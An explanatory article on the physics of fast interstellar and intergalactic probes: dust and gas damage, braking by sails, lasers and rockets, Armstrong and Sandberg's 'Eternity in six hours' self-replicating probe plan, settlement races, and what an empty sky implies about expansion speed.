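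A needle-shaped probe must also keep pointing forwards. It picks up electric charge in flight, and according to *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017), the interstellar magnetic field could then turn it and expose its unprotected sides.

The sail may need no shield, because a sheet less than a micrometre thick stops very little of what hits it. Hoang and colleagues cite James Early and Richard London, who found that a grain would probably punch a hole of about its own size. If so, typical grains would remove about 0.01% of the sail's area on the way to Alpha Centauri. Benford also says that a sail flying face-on should survive almost undamaged and that only the payload would need protection.

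Gas also causes slower damage. Hydrogen nuclei hit the probe with about 19 million electronvolts (MeV) each and come to rest inside it. Drobny, Cohen and colleagues, in *Damage to Relativistic Interstellar Spacecraft by ISM Impact Gas Accumulation*, found that the trapped gas can form bubbles and blisters until the surface flakes away. Stopping the particles also produces X-rays within the shield, as Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022) describe in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*. Long concluded that a shield thick enough for dust would usually stop the hydrogen too, but he used 10 MeV particles, equivalent to a speed of about 0.15c. At 0.2c the nuclei penetrate roughly three times as far, about 2 mm into graphite, so they would pass through his thinnest graphite shield.

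Heating is a minor problem at this speed. Long gives a temperature of 135 K for the front of a needle-shaped probe whose sides radiate the heat away. He attributes this to a heat flow of 0.29 watts per square metre, but that figure includes only the heat from dust. The temperature corresponds to about 190 watts per square metre, which gas at one atom per cubic centimetre would supply.

The chance of a fatal collision is much less certain. A grain more than 15 micrometres in radius would vaporise a one-gram needle. Such grains hardly exist in the standard model of interstellar dust, and Hoang and colleagues put the chance of meeting one at 10⁻⁵⁰. However, spacecraft and radar have detected more large grains near the Sun than this model predicts. From the measured numbers, Hoang and colleagues calculate an 8 × 10⁻⁸ chance of meeting a grain above 10 micrometres in 20 years. This figure appears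 to leave out the probe's speed. Interstellar grains drift through the Solar System at tens of kilometres per second, and a probe at 60,000 km/s would run into them about 2,000 times as often, which raises the chance to roughly 1 in 5,000. Another model the paper cites gives about 1 in 100 for grains above 5 micrometres, but it describes the plane of the planets, and the route to Alpha Centauri leaves that plane. A project that launched hundreds of cheap probes could accept any of these odds.

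The calculations for gas use laboratory measurements of the tracks that fast, heavy atoms leave in quartz and graphite, but no such measurements support the calculations for dust. According to Bailer-Jones, nobody had tested dust impacts even at 0.05–0.1c as of November 2026.

### Closer to the speed of light

The damage grows steeply with speed. Sandberg gives the power that gas delivers to each square metre of a probe's front as:

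I = γ(γ − 1)ρc²v

Here ρ is the density of the gas, γ is the Lorentz factor, and v is the speed at which the probe sweeps up the gas. The term (γ − 1)ρc² is the kinetic energy in each cubic metre of gas. The extra γ appears because relativity makes the gas denser in the probe's frame. The table uses a density of 10⁻²¹ kg per cubic metre, or about 0.6 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre. The temperatures are for a flat front that absorbs all this energy and radiates it forwards.

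| Speed | Energy of a typical grain | Heating by gas | Front temperature | Energy per hydrogen nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2c | 0.6 J | 0.11 kW/m² | 210 K | 19 MeV |
| 0.5c | 4 J | 2.4 kW/m² | 450 K | 145 MeV |
| 0.87c | 27 J | 47 kW/m² | 950 K | 940 MeV |
| 0.99c | 160 J | 1,150 kW/m² | 2,100 K | 5,700 MeV |

Sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun supplies about 1.4 kW per square metre. At 0.99c, a quartz front would melt, but a graphite one, which withstands about 4,000 K, would not.

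Radiation becomes a problem well before heat does. At 0.5c, hydrogen nuclei penetrate about eight centimetres of graphite, so they would pass through a gram-scale probe. Its electronics would absorb several grays of radiation per second, and even chips hardened to survive 10,000 grays would reach that dose in about half an hour. Stopping the nuclei would take about 18 grams of graphite per square centimetre of the probe's front, and at 0.87c the shield would need to be more than a metre thick. Probes that fly this fast within a galaxy, where the gas is far denser than between galaxies, must therefore be much heavier than Starshot's.

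### Stopping at the star

Starshot's probes cannot brake. To stop, a probe would have to lose all the momentum the laser gave it. At 0.2c, it would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 42 minutes, so it would have a few hours at most to study a planet.

A second laser at the destination could slow the craft, but somebody would have to get there first to build it. Forward suggested using the laser at home instead. The outer part of the sail would detach, fly ahead and reflect the beam back onto the rest of the craft to slow it down. Benford mentions such a reflector for missions to Mars, but the beam's spread makes the idea much harder at another star. Proxima Centauri is two million times farther away than a Starshot sail is at the end of its acceleration, so the array's diameter multiplied by the sail's would have to be two million times larger to put even the same small share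 of the light on the sail. An array and a sail each about 150 km wide would be enough.

The target star's light can also slow a sail, but only a little. Bailer-Jones estimates that future solar sails diving close to the Sun could leave at tens or even hundreds of kilometres per second. The same process in reverse limits how much speed a sail could lose at a similar star. A perfect mirror as light as Parkin's sail could lose at most about 760 km/s, or 0.25% of c, when passing five stellar radii from a star like the Sun. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the sail's mass per unit area. A mirror as light as graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, could lose about 4% of c, but real graphene lets nearly all light through. Proxima Centauri is also hundreds of times dimmer than the Sun.

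Drag against the interstellar gas offers more stopping power. A magnetic sail is a superconducting loop whose field pushes against charged particles in the gas, and an electric sail does the same with a grid of charged wires. Bailer-Jones reports that both could slow a probe significantly, but they would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even if made from materials lighter than any that exist.

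A laser could in principle launch something that heavy. Parkin (2022), in *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails*, describes a 100,000-tonne vessel, 74 km in diameter, that accelerates at one Earth gravity to 0.07c. By the 2P/c rule, it would need at least 1.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, nearly the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Magnetic sails are a better match for fusion rockets, which already weigh thousands of tonnes. If drag did all the braking, a rocket with the exhaust velocity of Project Daedalus could cruise at 0.12c and stop with a mass ratio of 37 instead of 1,400, not counting the sail's mass.

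## Launching at 50% to 99% of light speed and stopping at another galaxy

A probe accelerated by a fixed launcher only has to carry fuel for braking. If it also had to accelerate itself to the same speed, it would need the square of that mass ratio. *Eternity in six hours* builds on this idea and proposes sending a self-replicating 30-gram payload to every reachable galaxy. The launcher could supply almost any speed, so the braking rocket limits the probes to 0.5c with nuclear fission, 0.8c with fusion and 0.99c with antimatter.

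Nobody can build any of this yet. The paper assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including life and intelligence, and that machines will be able to take over any task people can perform.

### Power from a dismantled planet

The launchers draw their power from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm from Mercury's material, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, that a tenth of this power lifts material into space, and that half of the material is suitable for collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. On these figures, each square kilometre of collectors provides enough energy in five years to launch several hundred more square kilometres,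 so about six rounds would use up the planet. In the paper's simulation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years.

The exact efficiencies matter little if the collectors and factories can keep producing more of themselves. In his 2018 talk *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong calls this self-replication the main assumption. Without it, dismantling Mercury would take unreasonably long.

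Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching the probes with electromagnetic guns, lasers or particle beams, but do not work out a design. They assume that half of the power reaches the probe. A gun that accelerates a probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need a track four times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to reach 0.8c. Beams need no track but must stay focused over a similar distance.

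### Braking without help from the target

The braking rocket's exhaust velocity depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that turns into energy:

vₑ/c = √(2η − η²)

Fusing deuterium with tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, gives an η of 0.375%. Armstrong and Sandberg reduce this to 0.356% because 5% of the rocket is structure, which it gradually breaks up and expels as well. The exhaust velocity is then 0.0843c. For a payload of 30 grams, the relativistic rocket equation gives the mass needed to stop from 0.8c:

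30 g × exp[(c/vₑ) artanh 0.8] = 30 g × e¹³ ≈ 13.6 tonnes

| Speed to lose | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 79 g | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 0.8c | 208 g | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 0.99c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than Jupiter |

Armstrong and Sandberg choose one speed for each fuel and round the masses up to 35 tonnes for fission at 0.5c, 15 tonnes for fusion at 0.8c, and 5 kg for antimatter at 0.99c.

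They name rocket efficiency as one of the two most vulnerable parts of the design. Their fission engine uses 90% of the theoretical energy, while they say current reactor designs could reach just over half. At 50%, the fission probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes instead of 31. Their assumptions about the fusion engine are also optimistic. With the exhaust velocity of Project Daedalus, about 10,000 km/s, stopping 30 grams from 0.8c would take a probe with a starting mass of six billion tonnes. The engine must also shrink as the rocket consumes itself. When one kilogram of the probe remains, all its machinery can weigh only 50 grams.

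The fuels cause further problems, which the paper does not discuss. Half of any stock of tritium decays every 12 years, and fusing it produces neutrons that a magnetic nozzle cannot direct. Daedalus's mixture of deuterium and helium-3 would largely avoid both problems. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, and about 60% of the galaxies within range at 0.5c are more than ten billion years' flight away. Less than a thousandth of the uranium-235 would be left on reaching them. Thorium would last long enough, but the probe would have to convert it into fissile uranium before using it.

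On the other hand, Armstrong and Sandberg ignore the speed that probes lose to cosmic expansion. For about two-thirds of the galaxies within range at 0.8c, the universe will have at least doubled in scale before the probe arrives. The probe will then be moving at 0.55c or less, and 50 kg will be enough to stop it. They also consider 1 kg probes that are launched at 0.99c towards the most distant galaxies and rely on expansion for nearly all of their braking.

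In his talk, Armstrong describes another way to brake, crediting the engineer Eric Drexler. The probe carries a gun and fires the payload backwards, or releases it with a sail and slows it with a laser. The payload doesn't carry its own braking fuel, so the rocket equation does not apply to it. Stopping 30 grams moving at 0.8c requires about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ joules. Less than six kilograms of fusion fuel could supply this at perfect efficiency, though the equipment would weigh far more than the fuel. Armstrong considers the laser more realistic because a gun would again need a very long barrel.

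### Six hours of sunlight

In the fusion case, sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes, and each needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules to reach 0.8c. The total is 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which a sixth reaches the probes after losses in the collectors and launchers. The launch uses all of the Sun's output for 21,600 seconds, or six hours, which is the source of the paper's title. The fission fleet needs 30 minutes. The antimatter fleet needs 2.3 hours, including the energy stored in the antimatter and assuming no energy is lost in making it.

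These times express amounts of energy, not launch schedules, since sending the fusion fleet in six hours would require 70,000 launches a second. Dismantling Mercury would take at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which is more than the launch needs.

The payload's mass matters much more. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit for a replicator, based on Freitas's probe and a NASA study of a self-replicating lunar factory. This is 17 million times their preferred mass, so each fusion probe would weigh 250 million tonnes and the launch would require 11,400 years of sunlight. They list 938 years for a fission version, but that figure covers only energy. The fleet would also need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Mercury contains, by their estimate of the planet's composition.

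The fusion plan would still work with either a heavy replicator or a poor engine, but not both. With 30-gram replicators and the exhaust velocity of Daedalus, the launch would take about 270,000 years of sunlight, which is still short compared with a flight of billions of years. With the same exhaust velocity and 500-tonne replicators, it would take about five trillion years of sunlight, hundreds of times longer than the Sun will shine.

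### Dust between galaxies

Dust is the other weak point that Armstrong and Sandberg concede. They assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, roughly a grenade blast, and repair the damage. At 0.99c, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram delivers that much energy. The redundancy R, the number of probes to send so that one is expected to arrive, is:

R = exp(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The paper uses 1 cm² for A and 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ per cubic centimetre for ρ. It gives d as 4.09 megaparsecs, but its own table of distances shows that this should be gigaparsecs. The exponent is then about 3.5, so R is about 34, whereas with megaparsecs the exponent would be 0.0035 and one probe would be enough. The paper gives R as 30.7 and rounds up to 40 probes per galaxy. At 0.5c and 0.8c, R is below two,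 so the paper's plan uses two per galaxy.

If each probe has a 1 in 34 chance of surviving, all 40 will fail about 30% of the time, so 40 probes would not guarantee an arrival, contrary to what the paper says. But the formula assumes that dust stays as dense as it is today, and the expansion of the universe will thin it out during the flight. Allowing for this lowers the exponent to about 1.3 and R to 3.6, which makes 40 probes more than enough.

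Armstrong and Sandberg's own formula does not support their warning that ten times as much large dust would make it "problematic" to leave the Local Group. With that much dust, a target 100 megaparsecs away, far outside the Local Group, would need only about 2.4 probes. The farthest galaxies would need about 10¹⁵ each, or about 330,000 if the dust thins as the universe expands. Even sending 330,000 probes to every galaxy in the antimatter plan would take only the energy of a little over two years of sunlight.

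The frontal area is a more serious problem, because R rises exponentially with it as well. A 5 kg probe could plausibly fold into a needle with a cross-section of 1 cm², but a 15-tonne probe that narrow would be 150 km long if it had the density of water. A more practical shape would meet thousands of times as many grains. But heavy probes can carry shields, and Sandberg estimates that a strong material could absorb up to 66 megajoules per kilogram before all its bonds broke. If a 15-tonne probe with a one-square-metre front could survive absorbing 1% of that energy per kilogram, three or four copies per target would be enough at 0.8c. The amount of dust is also uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure is an upper limit, because it comes from a search that found no dust halo around a distant quasar, and they had to extrapolate to larger grains.

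Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that probes might have to start from staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way, because dust is denser inside galaxies.

### Can a 30-gram machine build an industry?

Armstrong and Sandberg chose a mass of 30 grams for their replicator by analogy with living things. An acorn can weigh one gram and grows into a large, solar-powered structure that makes more acorns, and the smallest seeds weigh a millionth of a gram. The replicator would land on an asteroid, gather sunlight and extract materials with something like roots. Armstrong said in his talk that many people find the figure ridiculous, though he could not tell whether they thought it too high or too low.

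In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) argues that biology is a poor precedent. A cell grows in water that brings it raw materials, tolerates many errors and relies on natural selection to remove failures. A probe has to make precise parts from rock, on schedule, without that help. Marinko, a metallurgist, regards computer chips as the hardest part to make. If a factory can make only 99% of its own parts, it stops growing when its imported stock of the other 1% runs out, and a 30-gram machine can carry very little.

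Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that copying errors will eventually make any line of replicators break down. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan seems less vulnerable to such errors because it needs only two or three generations of probes. But growing from 30 grams to a Dyson swarm with half of Mercury's mass takes about 82 doublings, and errors could build up over those doublings. Life has avoided such a breakdown for billions of years, but only because natural selection removes most failed copies.

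The probe must also still work when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a probe whose contents can stay inert between stars can stay inert between galaxies. But Marinko treats even 50,000 years of ageing as a major obstacle for a slow interstellar probe, and many of these flights would last 100,000 times longer.

### Waiting for a faster probe

Because the flights are so long, a small gain in speed can justify a long delay. A later probe at speed v₂ overtakes an earlier one at speed v₁ before distance L if the delay is shorter than:

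L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

Traveling at 0.801c instead of 0.800c saves about 1.6 million years over a billion light-years, but only two and a half days on a flight to Proxima Centauri. These figures ignore cosmic expansion, which makes speed even more valuable. A probe launched at 0.801c can reach about 0.6% more galaxies than one launched at 0.800c, and a launch delay would have to last over 30 million years to put that many out of reach.

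Armstrong therefore advises taking plenty of time over research and then going very fast. This fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that delaying settlement wastes vast resources but losing the future altogether would be far worse. Bostrom estimates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

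Nearby galaxies are an exception, because settling them early provides resources for research and for later launches. Competition from rivals is a larger exception. Suppose one group launches at 0.5c today and another waits a million years to launch at 0.8c. The first group reaches everything within 1.3 million light-years before the second, including the whole Milky Way. The second group reaches everything farther away first, unless the first group uses the Galaxy's resources to launch faster probes or to stop the second group from launching.

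### Races between settlers

Sandberg analyses such races between groups that have already reached the limits of technology. If a group turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is:

v = c√(1 − f²)

Probes fly at 0.87c if they make up half of the mass, and at 0.995c if they make up a tenth. A group with more resources can therefore send equally heavy probes to the same targets slightly faster and reach every one first. The weaker group can concentrate on a few targets, but its rival can do the same if it notices. The weaker group does better to launch early and in secret.

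A weaker group can also win by expanding nearby first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55c, which would take 361 years. If the rival first spends between seven and 40 years collecting resources from nearby stars, it can launch a much faster probe and arrive after as little as 214 years. This assumes that it can use the new resources immediately. Sandberg cites an estimate that putting them to use would take about 40 years. That delay would cancel the rival's lead in this example but would hardly matter over millions of light-years.

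Competition need not use up most of the available resources. Dust and radiation limit how fast probes can travel, and beyond a certain speed extra energy brings little advantage. Rivals could still waste resources by sending huge numbers of probes in the hope that one arrives first. Sandberg's analysis assumes that nobody attacks a settled system, because its owners could destroy its resources before an invader took them.

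### What an empty sky implies about speed

If humans could settle other galaxies, older civilisations could have done so already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago could have reached the Milky Way from 2.57 million galaxies at 0.5c, or from 16.7 million at 0.99c. Probes launched five billion years ago at 0.99c could have reached it from 388 million galaxies. This makes the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is common, harder to resolve. Perhaps such civilisations are extremely rare, choose not to expand, or cannot build such probes.

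Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how rare expanding civilisations would have to be to leave our neighbourhood empty. In this model, expansion starts at random in galaxies from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spreads at a constant speed. At 0.1c, half of the universe is full today if expansion has started in one galaxy in a million. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. The required fraction falls a thousandfold because the volume each civilisation fills grows with the cube of its speed. An empty neighbourhood therefore puts a joint limit on how often civilisations expand and how fast they spread, but doesn't determine either one.

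Even that limit is open to question. Kipping assumes that no new observers arise in settled regions, so people like us would always find themselves in an empty region, no matter how much of the universe was settled.

Observers are also less likely to see a fast expansion before it reaches them, because the settlers arrive soon after the light from their first settlements. Olson (2018) modelled 81 scenarios in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*. In every scenario with expansion at 0.9c, observers in our position would see fewer than one galaxy-spanning civilisation on average. Seeing no aliens is therefore less surprising if expansion is fast.

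A different line of reasoning favours low speeds. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that gives more weight to theories that predict more observers in our situation. If civilisations at our stage appear at a rate n and a share q of them expand at speed v, the number that find themselves in unsettled space today is proportional to:

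n exp(−nqv³s)

The constant s depends on the history of planet formation and cosmic expansion. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude of n as equally likely. Averaging over n then multiplies the prior probability of each speed by 1/v³. Someone who initially thought maximum speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c were equally likely would become 99.9% confident in 0.1c, because slow expansion leaves far more room for civilisations like ours.

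Olson and Ord treat this as a prediction that Breakthrough Starshot would run into unforeseen difficulties near its target of 0.2c. The project has stalled, but it spent too little for the stall to be good evidence of a physical limit.

Searching the sky and finding no other civilisations can reduce or cancel the shift towards low speeds. If expansion were slow and common, many settled regions should be visible, so finding none is evidence against it. If a survey that found nothing could detect a share F of the visible civilisations, the factor 1/v³ becomes 1/[v³ + F(1 − v³)]. A perfect survey would cancel the shift. With F at 10%, the odds in favour of 0.1c over 0.9c would fall from 729 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1. Olson and Ord leave open the value of F for existing observations. The largest search that Olson cites covered about 100,000 nearby galaxies, but in nearly all of his scenarios the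 nearest visible civilisation would be at least 250 million light-years away.
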